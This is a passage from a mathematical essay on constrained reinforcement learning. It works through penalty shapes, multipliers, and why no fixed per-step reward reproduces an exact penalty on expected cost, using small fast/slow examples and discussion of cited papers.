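Over budget, the penalized objective has slope 3 − κ(p − 0.4), which reaches zero at p = 0.4 + 3/κ (for κ of at least 5, since p can't exceed 1). The best policy has p = 0.7 when κ = 10, p = 0.5 when κ = 30, and p = 0.41 when κ = 300. The violation shrinks as κ grows but stays above zero for every finite κ.

The cause is the slope of the penalty at the budget. Exceeding the budget by a small amount ε raises the return by 3ε and adds a penalty of only κε²/2, so a small enough violation always improves the penalized objective. With the plain hinge, the penalty is κε, which exceeds the gain for a violation of any size once κ is above 3. Burke reports a general version of this test, which Dimitri Bertsekas proved in 1975 for convex problems. The slope of the penalty just above zero violation must be at least the multiplier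 for the constrained optimum to remain optimal, and a slope strictly above the multiplier guarantees that the penalty introduces no other solutions. A squared hinge has zero slope there whatever its weight, so it fails whenever the multiplier has to be positive. If the best unconstrained policy is already within budget, a violation gains nothing and the squared hinge does no harm.

The product of the weight and the remaining violation is 3 in each case above (10 × 0.3, 30 × 0.1, 300 × 0.01), and this is the multiplier λ*. Bertsekas and Koksal (2000), in *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*, use this relation to recover multipliers from the limit of a series of squared-penalty problems with ever larger weights. The relation also suggests how a designer could correct the overshoot. With κ = 30 the policy overshoots by 0.1, so setting the budget to 0.3 would bring the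 expected cost to 0.4. But the correction is λ*/κ, and λ* is again unknown.

*CSPO* keeps the squared hinge and avoids the problem by also using a multiplier. Its effective weight on cost is the multiplier plus a term proportional to the violation. When the policy is far over budget, the extra term speeds up the return to safety. At the budget, that term is zero, so the multiplier alone must provide the full weight.

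Barrier penalties instead keep the policy below the budget. They grow towards infinity as its expected cost approaches the budget from below, so a fixed barrier changes the solution, as Milosevic and colleagues point out. In the one-step example, adding 0.3·log(0.4 − p) to the return moves the best policy to p = 0.3, which gives up a quarter of the attainable return.

### What the proof takes for granted

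The third step of the proof assumes that π* maximises the Lagrangian over every policy in the set. Linear programming guarantees this assumption for a finite CMDP with all randomised policies. A neural network can represent only some policies, so the achievable pairs of cost and return may not form a convex region.

The cosine problem from Ramirez and colleagues makes the danger concrete. With sin x limited to 0.6, the solution x* has a cosine of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.75. The exact penalty turns the function to minimise into

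cos x + κ[sin x − 0.6]+.

The theorem doesn't apply here, even though a weight of 1 is above the multiplier, because x* doesn't minimise the Lagrangian. With weight κ, the penalised value is 0.4κ at x = π/2 and 0.8 at x*. A weight of 1 therefore gives π/2 the lower value, 0.4, and the weight must exceed 2 before x* has the lower value.

One rule that needs no convexity is that the weight must exceed the largest ratio of extra return to excess cost among over-budget policies. In the cosine problem, this ratio is about 0.75 just past the budget and rises to 0.8/0.4 = 2 at the far end. In a finite CMDP, the trade-off curve is concave, so the ratio is largest just past the budget and the smallest multiplier is enough. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for network parameters, where that concavity can fail. Their proof starts from conditions that hold at any stationary point satisfying the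 constraints, then assumes that the point is a global optimum of the Lagrangian.

Even with the right weight, local search may miss the optimum. In the cosine problem with κ = 5, x* is the true minimum, but descent from any starting point above about 1.37 ends at π/2, which violates the limit. The sine curve is nearly flat there, so a small step back towards the limit raises the cosine but barely reduces the penalty. A larger κ shrinks the range of starting points that lead to π/2, but no finite κ eliminates it.

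For nonconvex problems, optimisation theory offers mostly local guarantees. Bertsekas and Koksal call a penalty exact if a strict local optimum of the constrained problem is also a local optimum of the penalised one. Burke shows that some finite weight achieves this for a given local optimum if and only if relaxing the constraint slightly can improve the objective by at most a constant multiple of the relaxation. Szepesvári expects gradient-based policy search to find only a locally optimal policy. Milosevic and colleagues add that a policy that reaches the budget early in training may settle in a poor local optimum along the boundary. They illustrate this with a schematic drawing but do not prove it. Their algorithm starts the penalty before the policy reaches the budget, at a threshold that moves closer to the budget as training proceeds.

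## Three senses in which no per-step reward can replace the exact penalty

Standard reinforcement learning software maximises the expected sum of per-step rewards, so it could be used unchanged if some per-step reward r′ could replace the exact penalty. The reward r′ could give every policy the same value as the exact penalty does, put the policies in the same order, or only have the same best policies. Each of these three senses implies the next, so a reward can fail to match the values and still be good enough for training.

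The reward r′ can be any function of state and action, and the designer may choose it with full knowledge of the environment, the budget and κ. The only restriction is that r′ stays fixed while the policy changes.

### The same values

Take one policy π₀ with expected cost below the budget and another, π₁, with expected cost above it. At the start of each episode the agent tosses a biased coin and follows π₁ with probability q and π₀ otherwise. This averages the two occupancy measures, so the value under r′ is

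(1−q)·⟨r′, ν₀⟩ + q·⟨r′, ν₁⟩,

which is a straight line in q. J_R and J_C are straight lines in q too. The penalised objective follows J_R until the expected cost reaches the budget, at

q* = (d − J_C(π₀)) / (J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₀)).

From there on, its slope is lower by κ(J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₀)), which is positive. Because it has a kink, it can't equal the value of any r′.

In the one-step example with κ = 5, "always slow" and "always fast" both score 0. A reward that matches both scores must be 0 for each action, so it gives every policy a value of 0. But the policy with p = 0.4 scores 1.2.

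The proof assumes that κ is positive and that there are policies on both sides of the budget. Without these assumptions the claim is false. If no policy can exceed the budget, the penalised objective is just J_R. If every policy has an expected cumulative cost of at least d, the objective is always J_R − κJ_C + κd, and a per-step reward with a fixed cost weight, r − κc + (1−γ)κd, reproduces it.

A problem with two decisions shows how the kink affects a sum over time. The agent chooses fast or slow twice per episode, with the same rewards and costs as before and a total cost budget of 0.8. The policy picks fast with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, so its expected cost is p₁ + p₂.

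| p₁, p₂ | Expected cost | Excess over 0.8 | Expected return | Objective with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the excess were f(p₁) + g(p₂), with one term for each step. Then the top and bottom rows together would contain the same four terms as the two middle rows, so the two pairs of rows would have equal sums. But the top and bottom rows sum to 0.8, and the middle rows sum to 0. So no functions f and g can give the excess, including functions that no per-step reward could produce.

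Raising p₂ from 0 to 0.8 adds 2.4 to the objective if p₁ is 0 but subtracts 1.6 if p₁ is 0.8. The right choice at the second step therefore depends on the probabilities the policy used at the first step, not only on what happened there. With p₁ = 0.8, one episode in five still begins with slow. After the first step, such an episode looks exactly like one from a policy that always begins with slow, but going fast next affects the objective differently.

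### Rewards with memory

This is why it doesn't help to let the reward depend on the whole episode, which is otherwise the natural repair. Let G(τ) be any number attached to a complete episode τ. Its expectation is

E[G] = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π) · G(τ).

The coin toss averages the probabilities of episodes just as it averages visit counts, so E[G] is again linear in q, but the penalised objective still has its kink.

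The conclusion also holds for memoryless policies, which real agents often have and which can't remember the result of a coin toss. When episodes have a fixed length, E[G] and J_R are both polynomials in the action probabilities. If E[G] equalled the penalised objective, the difference between J_R and E[G] would be the penalty κ[J_C − d]+, so the penalty would also be a polynomial. But the penalty is zero for every policy under budget, and a polynomial that is zero throughout an open region is zero everywhere. This contradicts the existence of policies over budget, for which the penalty is positive.

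Memory helps in one restricted case, when the environment and the policies are all deterministic. Each policy then produces a single episode, so the designer can set G for that episode to the policy's score. In the two-decision problem with κ = 5, choosing fast twice scores 6 − 5 × 1.2 = 0, choosing slow twice scores 0, and choosing one of each scores 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2. Setting G to 2 for episodes with exactly one fast choice, and to 0 otherwise, matches the scores of all four deterministic policies. But G no longer matches the objective when the agent randomises. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.4, the expected cost is 0.8 and the objective is 2.4, the best attainable, but E[G] is only 2 × 0.48 = 0.96.

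### The same ranking

A designer usually doesn't need to match values exactly, since doubling a reward doubles every value without changing behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over behaviour to its meaning. On this view, two rewards mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also use this order as their test, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so a reward has to rank the mediocre ones correctly too.

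The four deterministic policies of the two-decision problem provide a counterexample. Under any per-step reward, the values of fast-fast and slow-slow add up to the same total as the values of fast-slow and slow-fast, because both totals contain each step's reward for fast and for slow exactly once. With κ = 5, the exact penalty ranks both fast-slow and slow-fast above both fast-fast and slow-slow. A per-step reward with the same ranking would have to give fast-slow and slow-fast the larger total, so no such reward exists.

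Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found the same pattern in a two-state task where the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both optimal makes the other two policies optimal too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the same ordering among those that a per-step reward cannot produce but a nonlinear function of an expected return can. The exact penalty is such a function here because J_R is always three times J_C.

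Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that checks whether a reward exists for a given task. It computes the visit counts of the acceptable policies and of all policies that differ from one of them by a single action. It then uses a linear program to search for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal values and the others lower ones. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares are weak evidence of how often a budget would cause trouble, because people don't choose tasks at random. The study also leaves out randomised policies, which matter most for budgets.

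Skalse and Abate's result does cover them. They consider an environment with several reward functions and any rule that ranks policies by the expected totals J₁, …, J_k. Their Theorem 1 states that if some per-step reward produces this ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the given rewards with constant weights. For the exact penalty, the totals are J_R and J_C, so it's enough to check weighted sums of r and c. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and allows every probability distribution over them, whereas an environment may have infinitely many possible episodes and allows only the distributions that some policy can produce.

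The proof goes like this. Suppose r′ produces the ranking. Two policies with the same J_R and the same J_C tie, so they have the same value under r′. A step in the space of occupancy measures from one such policy to the other therefore changes nothing under r′. If this holds for every direction that leaves J_R and J_C unchanged, the value of r′ depends on those two totals alone, and since it is linear it must be

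w_R·J_R + w_C·J_C + a constant.

The remaining step is to generalize from pairs of actual policies to every direction in which the polytope extends. The proof starts from an occupancy measure x chosen so that a short enough step in any of these directions stays in the polytope and therefore reaches the occupancy measure of another actual policy.

Skalse and Abate justify this step with a lemma that the set of all occupancy measures is open, which would mean that every point has such room. The lemma is wrong because the set is a polytope that includes its boundary. At "always fast", for instance, p cannot increase. They take the lemma from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but there it covers only policies that take every action with positive probability. The later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*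 (2024) has the same restriction. The theorem still holds, because the proof needs only one point with room around it. The proof picks x arbitrarily, but should pick it from the polytope's interior.

Corollary 1 uses the theorem to test whether a per-step reward can produce the ranking that a formula U represents. A reward can do so only if U has the form f(w₁J₁ + … + w_kJ_k) for some strictly monotonic f. The exact penalty usually fails this test. Policies within budget tie if they have the same return, whatever their cost, so w_C must be zero. Among policies over budget, it takes κ more units of return to offset one more unit of cost, so w_C must equal −κw_R. For positive κ, both conditions can hold only if both weights are zero, in which case all policies tie.

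In the three-action example, "medium" has reward 2 and cost 0.4, and the budget here is 0.4. One policy picks fast 20 per cent of the time and another picks medium 30 per cent of the time, and both otherwise pick slow. Each has a return of 0.6, and their costs of 0.2 and 0.12 are within budget, so they tie. Tripling both shares, to 60 per cent fast and 90 per cent medium, gives equal returns of 1.8 but costs of 0.6 and 0.36, so only the first policy is penalized, by 0.2κ. Any per-step reward that ties the first pair must also tie the second, because tripling the shares triples each policy's difference in expected return from "always slow". Therefore, no per-step reward can reproduce the penalty's ranking for any positive κ.

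The argument about weights applies only if returns and costs can vary at least partly independently. With only fast and slow, J_R = 3J_C for every policy, so all attainable pairs of cost and return lie on one line. If κ is below 3, the penalised objective increases with p over its whole range, so it ranks policies exactly as the plain reward r does. Corollary 1 allows this because the objective is a strictly increasing, though kinked, function of J_R. If κ is 3 or more, the two rankings no longer match.

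The exception is of little use to a designer because a weight that low doesn't enforce the budget. The ranking also holds on a line where return falls as cost rises, but there the budget and the reward never conflict, so the penalty is unnecessary.

Skalse and Abate's Corollary 5 deals with constrained problems directly, but its objective, ConSat, is stricter than the exact penalty. ConSat ranks every policy that meets the constraint above every policy that doesn't. It orders those that meet it by reward and the rest by how close they come to meeting it. No per-step reward can produce this ranking unless the two signals already order all policies identically, or the threshold is at or beyond one end of what policies can achieve. With κ = 5, the exact penalty scores p = 0.5 at 1.0 and "always slow" at 0, while ConSat ranks "always slow" higher because it is within budget. Proving that no per-step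 reward can replace the exact penalty therefore requires the more general Corollary 1.

Their informal explanation is less convincing than the theorem. They suggest that some of these objectives, such as maximising the smaller of two expected totals, need a policy that tracks the reward so far. But memoryless randomised policies can match the expected totals of any policy with memory, so such objectives may need randomisation rather than memory.

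### The same best policies

A designer could drop the ranking requirement and ask only that r′ have the same best policies as the exact penalty, which is sometimes possible.

The occupancy measures that maximise a per-step reward form a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. Every face contains at least one corner, and corners correspond to deterministic policies. The maximisers of the exact penalty are the constrained optima when κ is above the optimal multiplier. If every constrained optimum randomises, no per-step reward can have the same set of maximisers as the exact penalty. In the one-step example, the polytope is a segment whose only faces are its two ends and the segment itself, so the set {p = 0.4} is not a face.

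This conclusion is stronger than the one about fixed cost weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ruled out weighted sums of the given rewards in their monitoring task. The argument about faces also rules out all other per-step rewards, because every deterministic policy in that task neglects at least one of the two sites.

According to Skalse and Abate, a per-step reward determines a list of permitted actions for each state, and the optimal policies are all those that keep to the lists. A reward can permit fast, slow or both, but if it permits both, it can't fix the proportions. For the same reason, no per-step reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A per-step reward also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because the lists would have to permit every direction in every state, which would also permit zigzags.

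Even if one of the constrained optima is deterministic, there may be no per-step reward whose optima are exactly the constrained optima. If fast had no reward either, every p from 0 to 0.4 would be a constrained optimum, including "always slow", but this interval is not a face. This would hardly matter to a designer, since a reward that selects "always slow" solves the constrained problem.

A per-step reward can also have exactly the same optimal policies as the exact penalty. In the three-action example with a budget of 0.4, "always medium" is the only constrained optimum, and it is also the only maximiser of r − λc for a suitable fixed weight λ. But no per-step reward reproduces the penalty's ranking of all policies in that example.

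A suitable per-step reward does exist whenever the constrained problem has a single, deterministic solution. For any deterministic memoryless policy π*, a designer can give a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action that π* would take and −1 otherwise. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point this out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and conclude that a reward can always express a goal that consists of a desired policy of this kind.

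But the designer has to solve the constrained problem to find π* before writing this reward. The reward also doesn't adjust when the budget changes. If the budget in the three-action example rises to 0.5, a bonus for medium still trains the agent to always choose medium, while the optimal policy under the exact penalty becomes a mixture of fast and medium. The bonus is also a poor guide for an agent that hasn't found π* yet. Choosing fast 40 per cent of the time and slow otherwise is within budget and returns 1.2, but it scores −1 under the bonus, the same as always choosing fast.

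### What follows for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári distinguishes two readings. The first is advice about research strategy, that the field will progress fastest by concentrating on problems with one objective. The second is the literal claim that one reward function is enough for any problem, and constrained problems count directly against it.

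Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a per-step reward can represent such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms (the discount factor may vary from step to step). The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory:

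- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same share of some third distribution C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference in utility between them by that step's discount factor. This axiom removes the need for the reward to depend on earlier steps. With only the first four axioms, the change in utility at each step still works as a reward, but it may depend on the whole history.

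The exact penalty assigns each distribution a score, so it satisfies completeness and transitivity. The score changes continuously with the mixture, so it also satisfies continuity, but it fails independence. Take the one-step example with κ = 5, and let A be p = 0.4 and B be "always fast", which score 1.2 and 0. Mix each of them half and half with "always slow". A becomes p = 0.2 and scores 0.6, while B becomes p = 0.5 and scores 1.0, which reverses their order. Independence is one of the four axioms that even a history-dependent reward requires, so no such reward can reproduce this ranking. By contrast, Bowling and colleagues find that the two-state task of Abel and colleagues breaks only the fifth axiom, and they cite later work that resolves it with a richer state.

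A strict constraint, under which any policy within budget beats any policy over it, can violate continuity as well as independence. Bowling and colleagues show both failures in an environment with two actions. In the one-step example, "always slow" ranks below p = 0.4 and above "always fast". Mixing even a little of "always fast" into p = 0.4 puts the policy over budget and so below "always slow", which means no mixture of the two ties with "always slow". The exact penalty still violates independence, but it satisfies continuity. With κ = 10, a mixture of two parts "always fast" to five parts p = 0.4 scores 0, the same as "always slow".

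How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether independence is a reasonable requirement. Bowling and colleagues concede that people once found it implausible, but defend it with an example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads to one that pays a banana on heads, when both pay chocolate on tails. The chocolate shouldn't matter, because it's the same either way. Under a budget on average cost it does matter, because the episodes that end in "chocolate" affect how much of the budget is left for the others. Someone with one electricity allowance for a thousand runs has good reason to care how much of it those episodes use.

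A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the real goal concerns the thousand runs together, and that they should count as one long episode. That changes the objective, because it penalizes the cost that actually occurs in the long episode instead of the expected cost. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis, but they conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal.

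Other authors take the axioms as a reason to look beyond rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends staying open to other ways of expressing goals, partly because a single reward cannot express that two goods are incomparable. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a survival budget as a constrained problem, and uses the failure of independence to argue against a single reward. The argument is right about ranking but goes too far as a claim about how the animal ends up behaving, because if the best way to forage is deterministic, some reward has it as its only optimum.

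### A changing reward instead of a fixed one

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses a sequence of rewards rather than a single fixed one, so it does not contradict this section, though its title seems to. A convex MDP is the problem of minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure. The exact penalty with its sign reversed is such a function, since it adds a hinge to a linear term. The paper's first lemma is that, for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. It relies on the same argument about deterministic policies, with entropy as the example.

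Zahavy and colleagues write the objective as a game. In each round, one side sets a cost for every state and action, and the other trains a policy on the resulting reward with any standard algorithm. For the exact penalty, the first side only chooses the cost weight, between 0 and κ. After K rounds, the gap between the average of the occupancy measures and the optimum is at most the sum of the two sides' average regrets, where regret is how much a side lost by not playing its best fixed choice from the start. With suitable algorithms for both sides, this sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

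The one-step example with κ = 5 can be played by hand. A simple rule for the opponent is to set the weight to 5 if the average cost over all rounds so far is over budget and to 0 otherwise.

| Round | Cost weight | Reward for fast | Best policy | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | always fast | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | always slow | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | always slow | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | always fast | 0.5 |
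| 5 | 5 | −2 | always slow | 0.4 |

After five rounds, the average is the constrained optimum, though no single round produced it. The agent can achieve this average by picking one of the five policies at random for each episode, or by converting the average visit counts into a single policy, here p = 0.4.

This rule is known as follow the leader, and its guarantee holds only under further assumptions. Zahavy and colleagues note that it is harder to use with strict constraints, because the opponent can then raise the weight without limit. Capping the weight at κ removes that difficulty, but the opponent still needs to know the average cost of each policy. Zahavy and colleagues assume a good opponent when they bound how many samples the method needs, and they name estimating the visit counts from sampled episodes as the main challenge in building one.

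## Hinges on single steps, single episodes and batches

The exact penalty averages cost over episodes and then applies the hinge. Many published penalties apply the hinge earlier. The formulas look similar and are easy to confuse, but the penalties limit different quantities, and some are ordinary per-step rewards. In the table, C is the total cost of one episode, Ĉ_n is the average total cost of n episodes, V_C(s) is the expected future cost from state s, and δ is a limit for a single step or state.

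| The hinge applies to | Penalty | What it limits | Is it a per-step reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| each step's cost | κE[Σ_t [c(s_t, a_t) − δ]+] | the cost of any single step | yes |
| each episode's total | κE[[C − d]+] | the cost of any single episode | yes, if the state records the cost so far |
| a batch's average | κE[[Ĉ_n − d]+] | the average over n episodes | only if the batch counts as one long episode |
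| expected future cost from each state | κE_s[[V_C(s) − δ]+] | the expected cost still to come, wherever the agent is | no |
| expected cost (exact penalty) | κ[J_C − d]+ | the average over all episodes | no |

### Single steps

A hinge on each step's cost changes the reward to r(s, a) − κ[c(s, a) − δ]+. This is a fixed number for each state and action, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. It penalises each step's cost above δ and ignores the total. With δ = 1, ten steps that cost 1 each incur no penalty, but a single step that costs 10 incurs a penalty of 9κ. If the cost is 1 for unsafe steps and 0 otherwise, the hinge equals (1−δ)c for any δ between 0 and 1, so the penalty is the cost multiplied by a fixed weight, κ(1−δ).

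To be a per-step reward, the hinge has to act on the cost itself. Li and colleagues limit the average cost at each step, taken over all episodes, and a hinge on that average is nonlinear in the same way as the exact penalty.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, subtract a squared hinge for each constraint at each time step to control a simulated bioreactor. They consider a limit on expected values inadequate for most engineering problems, where safety constraints must hold with high probability. A squared hinge penalizes small violations only slightly, so they also tighten each constraint by a margin and adjust the margins until simulated runs meet all the constraints often enough.

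A penalty only discourages costly steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the agent's proposed action at run time if the action's cost is above a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time.

### Single episodes

An episode's total cost depends on more than the current state and action, so a reward on the original states can't compute its hinge. The remedy is to record the cost so far in the state. Take an episode of T steps with no discounting, nonnegative costs and a budget d ≥ 0. Let C_t be the cost before step t, so that C_0 = 0 and C_{t+1} = C_t + c(s_t, a_t). At each step, subtract from the reward

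κ([C_{t+1} − d]+ − [C_t − d]+).

The extended state contains C_t, and adding the step's cost gives C_{t+1}, so this charge is a fixed function of the extended state and the action. In the sum over the episode, every hinge term except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

κ([C_T − d]+ − [0 − d]+) = κ[C_T − d]+.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the steps cost 4, 5, 3 and 2. The running total is 4, 9, 12 and 14, so the charges are 0, 0, 2κ and 2κ. They add up to 4κ, which is κ times the episode's excess over the budget. The charge is zero until the running total exceeds the budget. The step that crosses the budget is charged only for the part of its cost above the budget, and every later step is charged for its full cost.

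The extended problem is an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation holds and a critic can learn the value of each extended state. But its objective penalizes the expected excess over the budget, while the exact penalty applies to the excess of the expected cost, which no reward on whole episodes can express. If the budget is 10, a policy that always costs 10 and one that costs 0 or 20 with equal chance both have an expected cost of 10. The exact penalty is therefore zero for both, but their expected excesses are 0 and 5. The expected excess is never smaller than the excess of the expected cost, and the two are equal for a policy only if it doesn't mix episodes above the budget with episodes below it.

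In the fast/slow example with a budget of 0.4, each fast episode exceeds the budget by 0.6, so the objective is

3p − 0.6κp = (3 − 0.6κ)p.

The best policy is p = 1 when κ is below 5 and p = 0 when κ is above 5. At κ = 5 all policies tie, so no weight makes p = 0.4 the only best policy. Every episode here has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the episode hinge is equivalent to a fixed cost weight of 0.6κ.

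With two decisions per episode and a budget of 0.8, the episode hinge gives a score of 3 − 0.2κ to an episode with one fast choice, 6 − 1.2κ to one with two, and 0 to one with none. For any κ between 3 and 15, the best policy chooses fast exactly once, so every episode costs 1 and the expected cost is also over budget. Above 15, the best policy is "always slow", which earns no return. A limit of 0.8 on expected cost would allow a return of 2.4. But if the limit applies to each episode, "always slow" is correct, because a single fast choice exceeds it.

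### Penalties for different kinds of risk

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) records the remaining budget in the state and replaces the reward with a large constant penalty at every step after the budget runs out. As the constant grows, the problem approaches one in which every episode must stay within budget. But once an episode is over budget, all actions receive the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to limit further cost.

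Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, record the accumulated cost and vary the charge. Different charges correspond to different limits on risk:

| Charge for an over-budget episode | What the optimal policy satisfies |
|---|---|
| infinite | every episode is within budget |
| weight × whole cost | a limit on expected cost, or on the probability of going over budget, if the weight is large enough |
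| weight × constant | the best return for some limit on the probability of going over budget |
| weight × excess | the best return for some limit on the expected excess |

The last row is the episode hinge. Jiang and colleagues relate it to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. In their proof, they take an optimal policy for the penalised problem and set the limit to its expected excess. If another policy had a higher return and no more excess, it would also have a higher penalised score, so the first policy wouldn't be optimal. The limit therefore follows from the weight, and the designer can't always obtain the limit they want. In the fast/slow example, the best policy's expected excess is 0.6 when κ < 5 and 0 when κ > 5, so a limit of 0.24 again corresponds only to the tie at κ = 5.

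Their main penalty applies to the whole cost of an over-budget episode. With a budget of 10, an episode that costs 10 has no penalty, and one that costs 11 has a penalty of 11 times the weight. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the agent is penalized for all its past cost in the single step that crosses the budget, and that the value function has to approximate this sharp jump. The hinge avoids the jump because the penalty it adds at any step is at most κ times that step's cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also bounds its per-step adjustments, by deriving them from a function with a bounded slope.

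If the return is discounted and the cost is not, the charge at step t must be divided by γ^t, as Jiang and colleagues do. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies a charge at step 200 by about 7.5.

For a limit on expected cost, their theorem guarantees only that a large enough weight gives a policy within budget. In the fast/slow example, the main penalty with weight λ gives (3 − λ)p, and their bound requires λ to be at least 7.5. The resulting policy is "always slow", which is within budget but earns none of the attainable return of 1.2.

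*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, the 2024 version of the paper, has the same gap in its worked example. An agent with a budget of 4 chooses among three routes and must take each at least 10 per cent of the time. Two routes have reward 8 and cost 5, and the third has reward 3 and cost 3. The paper's penalty produces a policy within budget at a weight of 1.1, while a fixed cost weight has to reach 2.6, which the paper presents as an advantage. Under both methods, the agent then takes the third route 80 per cent of the time, for an expected return of 4 and an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper prints 3.8). Taking it only half the time gives an expected return of 5.5 and an expected cost of exactly 4. The exact penalty makes this policy optimal for any weight above 2.5.

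Their experiments gave more favourable results. They added the penalty to two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning (Safe DQN) and soft actor-critic (Safe SAC), and averaged the results over five runs. In an 8×8 grid world, the agent had to reach a goal with an expected cost of at most 2, where each pit it crossed cost between 1 and 1.5. Both versions met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. An earlier method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward but incurred more than twice the allowed cost. Another, based on backward value functions, learned more slowly and never met the limit. In two robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the most reward among the methods that met it. It did only marginally better than WCSAC, a method designed for CVaR limits.

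Safe SAC also restricts the agent to actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost stays within the limit, so these results don't measure the penalty alone. Safe DQN has no such filter, so its similar reward in the grid world is better evidence for the penalty. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked there, but 0.001 had almost no effect. In the 2023 version, Jiang and colleagues concede that the starting weight and its lower bound may need tuning for each environment.

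Researchers are still studying the shape of the penalty. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares several shapes, including one that is zero up to the budget and rises continuously towards 1 beyond it. Because this penalty cannot exceed 1, it is only slightly larger for an enormous overspend than for a large one.

### Batches of episodes

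Expected cost is an average over infinitely many episodes, and as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, experiments can only estimate it from finitely many. Applying the hinge to a batch's average cost therefore doesn't give the exact penalty. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish an infinite-trials objective, which applies a function to the expected visit counts, from a finite-trials objective, which applies it to the visit counts of n episodes and then averages the results. The two are equal when the function is linear, as with an ordinary expected return, but they can differ for the hinge, because a batch above the cost limit incurs a penalty that a batch below it can't offset.

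A batch of one episode gives the episode hinge, and larger batches approach the exact penalty. In the fast/slow example, the number of fast choices in a batch follows a binomial distribution, which gives these values:

| Episodes per batch | Expected excess at p = 0.4 | Best p with κ = 5 | Best p with κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | any | 0 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
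| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| exact penalty | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For a finite batch, the best policy depends on the weight even when κ is well above 3. The policy goes slightly over budget if the weight is low and is too cautious if it is high. The expected excess at the budget shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so it falls by a factor of about three when the batch is ten times as large. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from running a policy for only n trials when it is optimal for infinitely many, and their bound shrinks at the same rate. The bound grows with the episode length, the number of states and the steepness of the objective, which for the hinge increases with κ.

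They list reward maximisation under a linear constraint among the problems that are the same in both views. This is correct when the constraint limits expected cumulative cost, but not when a hinge on the batch average replaces the constraint.

The batch hinge becomes a per-step reward if the whole batch is treated as one long episode and the state records the cumulative cost across it. The agent can then base its choices on the cost so far. In a batch of ten fast/slow episodes, it can choose fast in exactly four, which gives an average return of 1.2 and never exceeds the budget. A memoryless policy with p = 0.4 has the same average return but exceeds the budget in many batches.

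Mutti and colleagues found a similar advantage for memory in three small problems on exploration, investment risk and imitation, none of which had a cost budget. The best policies for a single episode were deterministic and used the history, while the best infinite-trials policies sometimes produced poor episodes. Their method turns any single-episode objective into a reward by recording the entire history in the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the episode length. For the episode hinge, it is enough to add the running total of cost to the state.

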